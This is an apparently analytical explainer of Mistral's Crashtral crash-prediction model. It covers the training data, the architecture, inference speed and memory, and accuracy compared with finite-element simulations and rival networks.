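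The pretraining meshes have 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, which rules out the Dodge Neon and the coarse Yaris as they appear in CarCrashNet, since both have fewer than 0.4 million. The 2007 Silverado fits, with 0.98 million. The Camry and the sedan described in *Development of a 2015 Mid-Size Sedan Vehicle Model* (Reichert and Kan, 2017) also fit. Each has 2.25 million elements, and models made mostly of shells have nearly equal numbers of nodes and elements. Even the largest of these meshes has far fewer nodes than the 20 million that Mistral gives for production vehicles.

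All the vehicles named here have combustion engines. If the ten pretraining vehicles come from this pool, they probably include no electric cars, which crush differently because they have a heavy battery under the floor and no engine block in front.

The centre's researchers build their models by reverse engineering. They measure a real vehicle, take it apart and reproduce it on the computer. Before taking the Ram apart, they had a specialist company measure its resistance to rotation about each axis. The Center for Collision Safety and Analysis' *2018 Dodge Ram 1500 FE Detailed Mesh Model v3 Validation* (2022) lists the real truck's weight as 2,317 kg with a full tank and the finished model's as 2,270 kg without fuel.

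The Center for Collision Safety and Analysis' *2012 Toyota Camry Detailed Finite Element Model* gives an average element size of 6 to 8 mm, a minimum of 4 mm and a typical time step of 0.7 microseconds. This is close to the 0.72 microseconds that the time-step rule allows for 4 mm of steel with the usual safety factor. At that time step, a 120-millisecond crash takes about 170,000 steps.

### What changed from run to run

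Every run is a full-width impact on a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h (35 mph), the speed of NHTSA's frontal rating test. Because the wall and speed are fixed, runs of the same vehicle can differ only in its design. The most likely differences are in thickness, material and geometry. Dotson reports that Mistral wanted a model that generalises across designs, materials and geometries. Razzaq does not say which properties Mistral varied or by how much.

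That list would be useful because a network is most reliable for the kinds of changes it was trained on. If Mistral varied only sheet thickness, for example, the network could still learn something about steel grades from the differences between the eight vehicles. But those vehicles also differ in shape, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the steel from the effect of the shape.

Impact speed is an input to the model, but it never varied in training. The network therefore had no way to learn how speed affects a crash. Suppose its first layer turns the speed $v$ into an internal number

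$$h = wv + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are parameters set by training. If $v$ always has the same value $v_0$, the training data determine only the sum $wv_0 + b$. Countless pairs of $w$ and $b$ give the same sum, and they all disagree at any other speed. An engineer could enter 35 km/h, one of the speeds in Euro NCAP's draft rules, and the model would return a deformed car. The real car would have only 39% of the kinetic energy it has at 56.3 km/h, and nothing in the pretraining shows the network what that does to the structure. The input becomes useful once someone fine-tunes the model on crashes at several speeds, such as those in CarCrashNet.

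The pretraining set has about 5,000 runs per vehicle on average, roughly as many as SHIFT-Crash has for its single Yaris. That is a large sample for predicting crashes of another variant of a pickup in the set, but for a car outside the set, the relevant sample size is closer to eight. Mistral's dataset has ten vehicles compared with three in the public ones, a smaller advance than in the number of runs.

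### What Mistral held out

Mistral left 15,225 simulations out of pretraining. They cover the two remaining vehicles and presumably also test crashes of the other eight. One test set that Schock reports has 873 crashes of a pickup, more than all the full-vehicle runs in CarCrashNet.

New variants of a familiar vehicle mostly test whether the network can interpolate between designs. An entirely new vehicle is a much harder test, and Mistral used an unseen pickup for this. Pickup 1 was probably among the eight pretraining vehicles, in which case the network had already trained on thousands of crashes of another pickup. That would make this test easier than one on a type of vehicle missing from the training data, because pickups usually have a separate ladder-shaped frame under the body and most passenger cars do not.

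### The cost of the dataset

The 55,049 simulations took about 12 million core-hours in OpenRadioss, the solver that CarCrashNet also uses. Each run took 218 core-hours, or a little over two hours on 100 cores. The whole set would take 50 days on a 10,000-core cluster, and it used 131 times as much computation as CarCrashNet's full-vehicle runs. The same number of physical crash tests would cost about $1.65 billion at Toyota's 2010 figure of $30,000 per test.

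218 core-hours is rather low for meshes of this size. Simulating the three vehicles in CarCrashNet took between 231 and 336 core-hours per million nodes. At those rates, 218 core-hours is enough for a mesh of about 0.65 to 0.94 million nodes, near the bottom of Mistral's range. Perhaps most runs used the smaller meshes, or Mistral had faster processors. A longer time step would also reduce computation, but it could make the data less accurate, as Elrefaie and colleagues found with the Yaris.

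### How closely the simulations match real crashes

Mistral's accuracy figures compare Crashtral with simulations. If $P$ is the network's prediction of some quantity, $S$ the simulated value and $T$ the value in a physical test, the error that finally matters is

$$P - T = (P - S) + (S - T)$$

Training reduces the first bracket. More simulations of the same kind do nothing about the second, however many Mistral runs.

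The developers of the public models compared them with physical tests. The Center for Collision Safety and Analysis' *Development & Validation of a Finite Element Model* (2016) reports that they validated the Camry model against NHTSA's frontal rating test, the same type of crash that Crashtral predicts. They later added side impact and roof crush. In the roof test, the simulated and real cars both earned the top rating, "Good" (Center for Collision Safety and Analysis, 2016). However, the real test pressed the roof slowly, while the simulation loaded it fast enough to change the strength of the metal. Agreement on a rating is therefore fairly weak evidence of agreement in detail. Public models can also contain errors that only later users find. According to NHTSA, researchers at Virginia Tech discovered a deficiency in the passenger airbag of the public Accord model when they used it for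 another project.

The Camry model was made for LS-DYNA, but Mistral ran its simulations in OpenRadioss. A vehicle model that matches a crash test in one solver may match it less well in another, because solvers differ in, for example, how they handle contact. The best evidence on this is the Yaris comparison by Elrefaie and colleagues, who ran the same frontal crash in both solvers and compared the results with two NHTSA tests at 56.2 and 56.3 km/h.

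| | OpenRadioss, coarse mesh | OpenRadioss, detailed mesh | LS-DYNA, coarse mesh | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak wall force (kN) | 655 | 630 | 588 | about 550 |
| Duration of wall force (ms) | 68 | 80 | 78 | about 100 |
| Peak internal energy (kJ) | 153 | 143 | 143 | – |
| Peak contact energy (kJ) | 18.9 | 14.1 | 8.8 | – |
| Energy error at the end (%) | 10.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | – |

Elrefaie and colleagues emphasise how close the detailed OpenRadioss run is to LS-DYNA, with differences of 7.2% in peak force, 2.6% in duration and 0.5% in internal energy. But the LS-DYNA run used the coarse mesh, so the two runs differ in both solver and mesh. When both solvers use the coarse mesh, the differences are 11%, 13% and 7%, respectively. Some of the close agreement may therefore be luck, with the finer mesh offsetting the effect of the solver. On the coarse mesh, contact energy, which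 comes from surfaces pressing and rubbing against each other, is more than twice as high in OpenRadioss as in LS-DYNA.

The difference from the physical tests is larger. The detailed run's peak force is 15% too high and its duration 20% too short. These errors are related, because stopping the same momentum in less time takes a higher average force. Stopping from 56.3 km/h in 80 milliseconds means an average deceleration of about 20 g, compared with 16 g over 100 milliseconds. A network could match such simulations to within a fraction of a g and still differ from a real crash by around 4 g.

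LS-DYNA gives almost the same short duration, so OpenRadioss is probably not the main cause. The public Yaris model may be too stiff, although its original developers reported that its total wall force in LS-DYNA passed their validation criterion. Part of the gap may also come from how the durations were measured. Elrefaie and colleagues count the time during which the force exceeds 3% of its peak, and the published 100 milliseconds is a round figure that may follow another definition.

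On this evidence, Elrefaie and colleagues consider their OpenRadioss runs suitable for learning overall deformation, force and energy, but think local accelerations and contact depend on the solver. This suggests that Crashtral's predictions of the general shape of the crushed front end deserve more confidence than its predictions of short peaks in deceleration. However, the comparison covers only one small car, whereas Mistral's dataset includes pickups.

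The physical tests also cover only the original designs. Nobody has built and crashed the thousands of variants that Mistral simulated, so the tests cannot directly show whether the simulations correctly predict the effect of a design change. If the model of a car is too stiff in every variant, much of that error cancels when an engineer compares two variants, but the error does not cancel if the change makes a rail fold differently in reality than in the simulation.

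## How Crashtral turns a vehicle mesh into a predicted crash

Crashtral takes the same kind of mesh that an engineer would give to the solver, along with the vehicle's parts and connectors, the impact speed, and a query time, which is the moment of the crash that the engineer wants to see. According to Razzaq, it predicts the displacement of every node and the von Mises stress and plastic strain of every deformable shell element. The network that makes these predictions, which Mistral calls Armadillo, is a transformer organised, like the mesh, into nodes, elements and parts.

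The public mesh of the 2007 Chevrolet Silverado is a good worked example, whether or not Mistral trained on it. It has 719 parts, 7,136 spot welds and roughly a million elements.

### Cutting the vehicle into patches

Armadillo cuts each part into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements and turns each patch into one token. With elements 10 mm across, a full patch is a piece of sheet metal about 11 cm square.

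The cuts follow geodesic distance, the shortest distance along the surface. In a hollow square rail 6 cm wide, the centres of two opposite walls are 6 cm apart in a straight line but 12 cm apart along the metal. Grouping by straight-line distance could put pieces of both walls into one patch, even though one wall may buckle inwards while the other buckles outwards. A geodesic patch is one connected piece of sheet, so its nodes tend to move together. It also never spans two parts, so it normally has one thickness and one grade of steel.

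With a limit of 128 elements per patch, a million elements need at least 7,813 patches. Razzaq gives about 10,000, or an average of 100 elements per patch, presumably because parts rarely divide evenly and a small bracket needs its own patch. Mistral writes that the model reduces "millions of nodes to a few thousand tokens", which slightly understates the number of tokens, since two million elements need at least 15,625 patches.

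The saving comes from the way attention works. From each token $i$ the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. It then updates the token with a weighted sum of all the values:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

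where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The network computes one weight for every pair of tokens, so replacing a million elements with 10,000 patches cuts the number of weights from $10^{12}$ to $10^8$. That is 10,000 times less work in each attention layer.

Memory used to be an even bigger problem than computation. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that in 2022 a language model reading a million tokens would have needed over 130 terabytes of graphics processor (GPU) memory on top of its parameters, or about 130 bytes per pair of tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would need 13 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. The FlashAttention method has since removed the need to store the whole table of weights, but it still has to compute them all,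 so grouping the mesh remains worthwhile.

At 100 elements per patch, a mesh of 20 million elements still has 200,000 patches and 40 billion pairs of patches. The mesh is 20 times larger than the Silverado's, but attention between patches takes 400 times as much computation.

### Passing information through the vehicle

All the patches take part in the same attention step, so information about the bumper can reach the cabin floor in one layer. In the message-passing network that Nabian and colleagues tested, information travelled only about 15 cm in 15 rounds.

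Armadillo also has one token for each part, and these tokens exchange information across the whole vehicle. This takes very little computation, since 719 parts make only about 517,000 pairs, and it lets the network directly represent interactions between whole parts. An engine block, for example, hardly deforms in a frontal crash, but it is pushed back towards the cabin and limits how far the structure in front of it can crush.

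Armadillo turns each spot weld, bolt, joint and adhesive bond into a connector token, because patches and parts alone don't represent how the vehicle is held together. Two sheets that lie flat against each other may have the same shapes whether or not they are joined, but they can slide apart if nothing joins them. According to Mistral, connector tokens exchange information with the patches they hold together through cross-attention, in which tokens of one kind take information from tokens of another kind.

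This restriction saves a lot of computation. The Silverado's spot welds alone would add 7,136 tokens to about 10,000 patches, and processing them all in one attention step would nearly triple the number of pairs. If each weld joins two patches, the restricted version needs only about 14,000 weld-patch pairs. Moving a weld changes which patches exchange information through it, so the design change reaches the network directly.

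Contact is harder to represent, because the surfaces that will collide are not yet touching in the undeformed mesh. A solver searches for contact, as does the block added by Curtosi and colleagues, but none of the components Razzaq lists does. Armadillo has to learn from examples that the radiator will hit the engine, and attention lets patches of the two parts exchange information before the parts meet. Nothing in this design prevents two predicted sheets from passing through each other. The pole-impact study suggests that this weakness is tolerable, since the best network without a contact block had an average error only 0.7 mm larger than that of the best network with one.

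### From whole parts to single nodes

After the attention layers, a decoder turns the tokens back into a deformed vehicle, from coarse to fine. It first predicts a rigid motion for each part, meaning a shift and a rotation without any change of shape. It then corrects each patch with a further rigid motion and a quadratic deformation, which bends the patch into a smooth curve. Finally it adds a small correction, called a residual, for each node. In simplified form, the displacement of node $i$ is

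$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{part}} + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{patch}} + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{quad}} + \mathbf{r}_i$$

In a hypothetical example, a front rail as a whole moves 400 mm. The patch around one of its nodes moves 60 mm less because the metal ahead of it has stopped, bending adds 8 mm, and the residual is 1 mm.

The coarse stages need far fewer numbers than predicting every node separately, which takes almost three million. A rigid motion takes six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation, so all the Silverado's parts together need about 4,300. A quadratic deformation adds nine more if it depends on the two directions along the sheet, which makes 15 per patch and about 150,000 for the vehicle.

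This order suits crashes because much of the motion involves no deformation. If a part 50 cm long turns by 10 degrees, one end moves 87 mm relative to the other while the metal keeps its shape. A network that predicted each node independently would have to reproduce this pattern at thousands of nodes, and small mismatches between neighbouring nodes would look like stretched metal. On a mesh with 10 mm elements, a mismatch of 0.1 mm amounts to a strain of 1%, eight to ten times the strain at which mild steel yields. Using one rotation for all the nodes of a part avoids these mismatches at that stage.

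The quadratic stage suits sheet metal, which folds mostly by bending. If an 11 cm patch bends into an arc with a radius of 20 cm, its edges move about 7.5 mm out of the original plane, and a quadratic reproduces the bent shape to within 1 mm. A quadratic can't reproduce a sharp 90-degree crease across the middle of the patch, and even the best fit would leave errors of about 5 mm for the residuals to correct. The tightest folds, which absorb much of the crash energy, therefore depend most on the last stage.

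Seams between patches also depend on the residuals. Neighbouring patches receive separate corrections, which may not agree along the shared edge. If one patch ends up 2 mm higher than its neighbour, the node stage has to smooth out the step.

### Stress and strain

A solver calculates strain from the displacements and stress from the strain. In Mistral's description of Armadillo, a node decoder predicts the displacements, and a separate element decoder predicts the strain and stress.

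There is good reason to predict stress separately from displacement, because small errors in displacement produce large errors in calculated stress. Steel is so stiff that a strain of just 0.1% produces a stress of around 200 megapascals, close to the yield strength of mild steel. In a 10 mm element, that strain changes the length by only a hundredth of a millimetre, so even a network that placed every node to within a millimetre would be far too imprecise for calculating stress from its displacements.

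Another problem is that plastic strain depends on the metal's history as well as its current shape. If a strip bends and then straightens back to its original shape, the plastic strain from both movements adds up, but the final positions of the nodes don't show it. Armadillo can learn from the simulations where this is likely to happen.

The disadvantage of separate decoders is that their predictions may be inconsistent. The network could predict a sharply folded panel with almost no plastic strain, which a solver would never produce. An engineer can check for these inconsistencies to find regions where the predicted shape, the predicted strain, or both are wrong.

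The stress and strain outputs also cover only deformable shells. About 6% of the Silverado's elements are other types, such as the solid blocks engineers use for thick components. For those, Crashtral predicts only how the nodes move.

### Any moment in one pass

A solver takes 100,000 or more steps to simulate a crash. Crashtral predicts the vehicle's state at a requested time in one pass, always starting from the undeformed mesh. This makes it a time-conditional model. Nabian and colleagues found this approach about as accurate as rollout training on their simplified car body.

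Crashtral predicts each frame independently, so an engineer who only wants to know how far the footwell has moved at 70 milliseconds can request that frame alone. This also means that errors can't build up over the crash, and that separate GPUs can calculate all the frames at the same time, whereas a solver has to calculate its steps in order.

Training is also easier. Rollout training must keep the intermediate results of every step in memory unless it recomputes them. With 24 steps, that would take roughly 24 times as much memory as a single frame, which would be impractical for a mesh that nearly fills a GPU with one frame.

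The drawback is that nothing forces predictions for different moments to be consistent with each other. In reality plastic strain can only increase, but the network could predict 12% for an element at 50 milliseconds and 11% at 60. It could also predict positions that imply a sudden change of speed with no force to cause it. The network probably avoids gross errors of this kind because it learned from simulations that obey the physics, but the method doesn't rule them out.

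This matters most for deceleration, which engineers would have to calculate from positions at successive moments. As with the earlier networks, small errors in position then become large errors in deceleration. At 5-millisecond intervals, a 1 mm error in a single frame changes the calculated deceleration by about 8 g. The real effect is probably much smaller, because errors that neighbouring frames share largely cancel out. Its size depends on how smoothly the network's errors vary over time, which an average displacement error doesn't measure.

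A time-conditional model also needs a separate pass for each frame, so predicting a whole crash of 24 frames takes 24 passes, whereas the one-shot networks that Akhare and colleagues tested output every frame in a single pass. The 24 passes may share some of the calculation. If the query time enters only at the decoder, the attention layers can run once for all the frames, but if it enters at the start, each frame needs the full calculation.

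### Model sizes and memory

Mistral trained Armadillo in three sizes.

| Size | Parameters | Storage at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| S | 29 million | 0.06 GB |
| M | 358 million | 0.7 GB |
| L | 1.5 billion | 3 GB |

Even the largest model is small by the standards of language models, and its parameters would fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The mesh takes up far more memory than the parameters, especially during training, when the GPU has to store the intermediate results of every layer.

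Patches also reduce memory use. Consider as an example a hypothetical network with 24 layers that stores 1,000 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. If each node were a token, a mesh of 30 million nodes would need about 1.4 terabytes, ten times the memory of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes. With 100 nodes per token, it would need about 14 gigabytes. The node and element decoders still have to process the full mesh, but only at the end.

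According to Razzaq, training memory grows linearly with mesh size, and one H200 can train the M model on a mesh of 30 million nodes. Schock also reports that one H200 is enough for fine-tuning at that size. For larger meshes, context parallelism splits a single vehicle's mesh across several GPUs, and four H200s can handle 60 million nodes.

Four GPUs handle only twice as many nodes as one. They could handle 120 million if memory use grew in proportion to the mesh and splitting the mesh added no overhead. Splitting a vehicle between GPUs may take extra memory, or 60 million may be the largest mesh Mistral tried. The one-GPU figure is for the M model. The most accurate version, L, has four times as many parameters and probably needs more memory for the same mesh.

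Either way, the capacity is ample for current vehicles. Siemens' *Scalable vehicle crash design* puts today's crash models at 6 to 8 million elements and projects 26 million by 2030. Mistral's figure for production meshes, over 20 million nodes, is about three times Siemens' current figure and probably describes the more detailed meshes in use today. One H200 would also be enough for the meshes Siemens projects for 2030.

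These figures describe what fits in memory and do not measure accuracy. The largest mesh in pretraining had 2.7 million nodes, less than a tenth of what one GPU can hold.

### How fast is "in seconds"?

Mistral promises crash predictions "in seconds". Razzaq gives the most specific figure, reporting that one frame of a production-size mesh with 20 million nodes takes 9 seconds on one H200. The claim is therefore accurate for a single moment of the crash.

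A whole crash takes longer. Covering 120 milliseconds at intervals of 5 milliseconds requires 24 frames, and

$$24 \times 9\ \text{s} = 216\ \text{s} \approx 3.6\ \text{minutes}$$

if each frame needs a full pass. Smaller meshes are faster. The table scales the 9 seconds in proportion to the number of nodes, which is only a rough guide. Attention takes up a smaller share of the work on small meshes, which would make them faster than this, while fixed start-up costs would make them slower.

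| Mesh | One frame | 24 frames (every 5 ms) | 240 frames (every 0.5 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 million nodes (smallest in pretraining) | 0.3 s | 8 s | 1.3 min |
| 2.7 million nodes (largest in pretraining) | 1.2 s | 29 s | 4.9 min |
| 20 million nodes | 9 s | 3.6 min | 36 min |

Crashtral can probably predict a whole crash "in seconds", at 5-millisecond intervals, for the public vehicles in pretraining. For a production vehicle, it can predict only a single frame that quickly unless the engineer uses many GPUs. With 24 H200s, one for each frame, the whole sequence would take about 9 seconds, the same as a single frame.

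A resolution of 5 milliseconds is fine enough to follow how the front end folds. But FiniteNow's *Crash Test Simulation*, a guide from an engineering services firm, recommends extracting the vehicle's deceleration at sub-millisecond resolution for purposes such as tuning airbags and seat belts. At 0.5 milliseconds, simulating a 20-million-node vehicle would take 36 minutes on one GPU. An engineer who needs the motion of only a few points could save some of this time by decoding only those points, if the software allows it.

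Even Crashtral's slower runs are much faster than a solver, which can take up to 24 hours on a cluster for the most detailed models, about 400 times as long as 3.6 minutes on one GPU. Crashtral shortens only the calculation, so engineers still have to manually prepare a finished mesh with parts and connectors. When they change only the thickness of a sheet, they can reuse the old mesh, and the waiting time falls from hours to minutes or seconds.

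Fine-tuning takes much longer than prediction. A training step usually needs about three times as much computation as a prediction, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the network's parameters. On a mesh of 20 million nodes, that would take about 27 seconds per frame. One pass through 100 simulations with 24 frames each would take 18 hours on one H200, and training normally requires many passes. Using one randomly chosen frame from each simulation would cut a pass to 45 minutes. A carmaker can fine-tune the model on a single GPU, but will probably want several to finish in reasonable time.

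## How accurate it is on vehicles it has seen

Mistral compared Armadillo with seven other architectures on crashes of a single vehicle, which Razzaq calls Pickup 1. Armadillo had the lowest error. Its largest version placed nodes an average of 7.11 mm from their positions in the simulation, compared with 8.48 mm for the best of the others, SMART.

The networks in this comparison appear to have been trained only on Pickup 1. The results therefore show how good the architecture is, but they are only indirect evidence of how good the released model will be, because that model was trained on eight vehicles together.

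### Eight architectures on one pickup

Besides SMART, Schock names Transolver, CrashSolver, GeoTransolver and MGN-T (presumably a version of MeshGraphNet) among the rivals. Razzaq gives the displacement errors of the two best architectures at three sizes.

| Size | Armadillo (mm) | SMART (mm) | Armadillo's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7.80 | 9.22 | 15% |
| M | 7.33 | 8.81 | 17% |
| L | 7.11 | 8.48 | 16% |

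Armadillo's smallest version is more accurate than SMART's largest. Armadillo L has 52 times as many parameters as Armadillo S, but its error is only 9% lower, so architecture matters more than network size on this one vehicle.

The test set is probably the 873 pickup crashes that Schock mentions. If Pickup 1 has an average share of Mistral's 55,049 simulations, or about 5,500, then about 4,600 were left for training. The test crashes would then involve new variants of a truck on which the model had trained extensively. That would make the test easy, but also close to what an engineer needs late in a vehicle programme, when the archive holds thousands of runs of the same car.

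With 873 test crashes, the average error depends little on which crashes happened to be chosen. If the error varies from crash to crash by about as much as its average, 7 mm, the uncertainty of the average is 7/√873, or 0.24 mm. That is much less than the 1.37 mm difference between Armadillo and SMART. With only seven or eight test crashes, as in the studies by Nabian and Akhare, the uncertainty would be about 2.5 mm, and a 1.37 mm difference could easily be due to chance.

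Mistral did not train every architecture with the same amount of compute. According to Razzaq, Armadillo reached the lowest error with less compute, so its lead does not come from longer training.

The effort put into each network is harder to equalise. SMART was made for airflow averaged over time, so Mistral must have adapted it to moving, deforming structures, and someone else might have adapted it better. Such choices can matter a lot. When Elrefaie and colleagues ran four versions of their own CrashSolver on SHIFT-Crash, the errors ranged from 6.4 to 9.3 mm, a wider spread than the gap between Armadillo and SMART. But Armadillo's lead is nearly the same at all three sizes, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

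Surprisingly, an airflow network came second, ahead of CrashSolver, which Elrefaie and colleagues designed for crashes. On another measure, CrashSolver ranked ahead of the airflow network.

### Bending error

Razzaq reports bending errors of 0.71° for Armadillo, 0.92° for CrashSolver and 2.83° for SMART. SMART's displacement error is about a fifth higher than Armadillo's, but its bending error is four times as high.

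An error in degrees has to come from comparing angles, most likely the angles between neighbouring elements. If $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$ are arrows of length one that stick straight out of two adjacent elements, the sheet bends between them by

$$\theta = \arccos(\mathbf{n}_1\cdot\mathbf{n}_2)$$

and the bending error would be the average difference between the predicted and the simulated $\theta$.

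Displacement and bending errors can be almost independent. If a network puts an entire door panel 8 mm too far back, every node on it has a displacement error of 8 mm, but the panel has exactly the right shape and the bending error is zero. Now suppose instead that a network raises one row of nodes in a flat sheet by $\delta$ = 0.25 mm. With elements of length $L$ = 10 mm, the elements on either side tilt in opposite directions, and the angle between them is

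$$\theta \approx \frac{2\delta}{L} = \frac{0.5}{10} = 0.05\ \text{radians} \approx 2.9°$$

which is about SMART's average bending error. Adding a random quarter of a millimetre to a displacement error of 8 mm, on the other hand, changes the average by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. A surface can be visibly rough while its displacement error looks fine.

This kind of roughness is the most likely reason for SMART's poor result. SMART predicts each position independently, and nothing in its design makes neighbouring nodes err in the same direction. CrashSolver, by contrast, processes neighbouring pieces of a component together. Armadillo moves whole patches and bends them into smooth curves before it corrects single nodes, so neighbouring nodes share most of its error. In the pole-impact study, Curtosi and colleagues also got rougher surfaces from networks that don't pass messages along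 the mesh, which supports this explanation.

The network may instead be smoothing over sharp folds, which would also make the angles wrong. If it missed a 45-degree crease at 6% of the element borders and made no error at the rest, its average bending error would be 2.7°. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at the predicted surfaces or a separate bending error for the folded regions.

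These angles matter for sheet metal because when a sheet of thickness $t$ bends by $\theta$ over a length $L$, its outer surface stretches by about $t\theta/2L$. For a sheet 1.5 mm thick on a 10 mm mesh, a false bend of 2.83° corresponds to a strain of 0.37%, about three times the yield strain of mild steel. Armadillo's 0.71° corresponds to 0.09%, slightly below the yield point. An engineer looking at SMART's predicted shape could therefore see permanent damage in panels that the crash left undamaged. Crashtral predicts plastic strain with a separate decoder, whose accuracy these figures don't measure.

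### Occupant load, deceleration and velocity change

Schock gives the average errors for three safety measures on the 873 pickup crashes. SMART is again the closest competitor.

| | Armadillo | SMART | Armadillo's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion (OLC) | 0.70% | 0.82% | 15% |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65% | 7.37% | 23% |
| Velocity change | 0.36% | 0.45% | 20% |

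The absolute differences in the first and last rows are too small to affect the choice of network. For a vehicle with an OLC of 25 g, the two errors are 0.18 and 0.21 g. For a velocity change of 60 km/h, they are 0.22 and 0.27 km/h. Only the gap in peak deceleration could affect the choice, since at a peak of 40 g the errors are 2.3 and 2.9 g.

Peak deceleration also has by far the largest error for both networks, because it depends on how quickly the position error changes and not only on its size. Suppose the predicted position of a point on the cabin swings around the correct position by $A$ millimetres, with a period $T$. The error in deceleration then reaches

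$$\frac{4\pi^2 A}{T^2}$$

If $A$ is 1 mm and the swing takes 100 milliseconds, about the length of the crash, the acceleration is only 0.4 g. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the acceleration is 10 g. The displacement error is the same in both cases, so a network can rank well on displacement and still produce a deceleration curve full of false peaks.

The results in the table fit together well in this respect. An error of 0.36% in a velocity change of 60 km/h is 0.06 m/s. If the predicted velocities at two moments 5 milliseconds apart are both off by that much, in opposite directions, the average deceleration between them is off by

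$$\frac{0.12\ \text{m/s}}{0.005\ \text{s}} = 24\ \text{m/s}^2 \approx 2.4\ g$$

or 6% of a 40 g peak, close to the reported 5.65%. The same small error in velocity looks harmless over the whole crash and large over a twentieth of it. A peak is also a maximum, so it tends to pick out the moment at which a false spike adds to the real one.

The training objective may contribute too, as Nabian and colleagues suspected in the case of their own network.

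The "5 ms" in the table makes the task somewhat easier, whether it refers to an averaging window or the spacing of the frames. Averaging over five milliseconds would remove shorter spikes from both the simulation and the prediction. Faisal writes that the model tracks stress at five-millisecond intervals, which supports the second reading, and frames that far apart would also miss short spikes. The 5.65% figure therefore doesn't cover the sub-millisecond detail that engineers want for tuning airbags.

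OLC is much easier because, despite being a deceleration, it depends mainly on distances. In the example of a car that slows at a constant rate and crushes by 60 cm, the imaginary passenger has a distance $s$ of about 50 cm left to stop in once the restraint takes hold, and

$$\text{OLC} = \frac{V_0^2}{2s}$$

If a network puts the cabin's stopping point 7 mm too far forward, $s$ is 1.4% too long and the OLC is 1.4% too low. The reported error of 0.70% corresponds to 3.5 mm, about half of Armadillo's average displacement error. This is plausible because the cabin hardly deforms, so its position should be easier to predict than the crumple zone's.

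### The second OLC result

Razzaq lists a different OLC figure as Crashtral's best result, a mean absolute error of 0.56 g on 128 held-out crashes, with an R² of 0.96. That error is about three times the 0.18 g from the first test. It would equal 0.70% only if the average OLC were 80 g, more than three times the example car's, so the two figures must come from different tests.

Razzaq gives this result without naming the vehicle or the mesh, but the R² contains a clue. It compares the errors with the natural spread of the values:

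$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_k$ is the simulated OLC of crash $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of all the simulated values. Always guessing the average would give an R² of zero, and perfect predictions would give one. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.56 g means a standard deviation of about 0.70 g, and so a mean squared error of about 0.49 g². For that to be only 4% of the variance, the OLC values must have a standard deviation of about 3.5 g.

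That is a wide spread for variants of one vehicle at one speed. In the example car, raising the OLC by 3.5 g would require stopping the passenger in about 6 cm less distance. The 128 crashes may therefore include several vehicles, or one vehicle with drastic changes to its front end. They could be sixteen crashes of each of the eight pretraining vehicles, but programmers often choose 128 for other reasons. The crashes may also come from a test with fine-tuning on a new vehicle or a finer mesh, where larger errors would be likely.

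A high R² is easier to get when the designs differ a lot. If the model made the same errors on a set of similar variants whose OLC had a standard deviation of 1 g, its R² would be only about 0.5.

An engineer choosing between two variants mostly wants to know which one is better. If the true OLC values of two designs differ by 0.5 g and the errors in the two predictions are independent, the network would rank the designs correctly about 95% of the time with the accuracy of the first test and about 69% with that of the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Both percentages are probably too low, because the errors for similar designs tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel.

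### What "millimetre-scale" means

Mistral claims "millimeter-scale accuracy" for its predictions of structural deformation. On Pickup 1 the average error is about 7 mm, less than the length of a typical element, so the claim doesn't mean that nodes are normally within a millimetre of the right place.

Earlier work had already reached errors of about this size. CrashSolver's error was 6.4 mm on SHIFT-Crash, and Curtosi and colleagues reached 3.2 mm in their side impact. Both are lower than Armadillo's 7.11 mm, but they can't be ranked against it because they are root-mean-square errors on other vehicles, the second in a simplified model. The direct comparison on Pickup 1 is much better evidence of progress than the 7.11 mm figure.

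The average may also understate the error in the final shape, which engineers use to see how far the structure has pushed into the cabin. Nothing has moved at the moment of impact, so the error starts near zero. If it grew steadily for 80 milliseconds and then stayed constant until 120, an average of 7.1 mm over the whole crash would mean an error of 10.7 mm at the end.

More important is where on the vehicle the errors are. Imagine a mesh of one million nodes, 2,000 of which form the driver's footwell, a panel about 45 cm square. Two invented networks predict the same crash:

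| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the footwell (2,000 nodes) | 7.1 mm | 100 mm |
| Error everywhere else (998,000 nodes) | 7.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
| Average error | 7.10 mm | 7.09 mm |
| Root-mean-square error | 7.1 mm | 8.2 mm |

Network B has the lower average error, although it is wrong by 10 cm at the driver's feet. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, shows that there is a problem but not where it is. To find it, an engineer would need the largest error or a separate figure for the footwell.

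The real errors of such networks are probably less uneven than Network B's, but they aren't uniform. In Nabian and colleagues' test of Transolver, the predictions differed from the simulation mostly around the folds, where the deformation changes sharply from one spot to the next. In the side impact, the best network's predictions of survival space scattered by three times its average error. If the same ratio held for Armadillo, a critical distance in the cabin would be uncertain by around 2 cm. The comparison is loose because the crashes differ, but 2 cm is a more sensible working assumption than 7 mm everywhere. Curtosi and colleagues recommend judging a network by safety measures and the deformed shape as well as by its global error.

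Mistral's announcement includes an interactive viewer in which anyone can pick a vehicle and compare Crashtral's prediction with the reference simulation throughout the crash. The viewer can show deformation, stress or plastic strain. Users can spot a misplaced fold that an average would hide, but only in the crashes Mistral chose to include.

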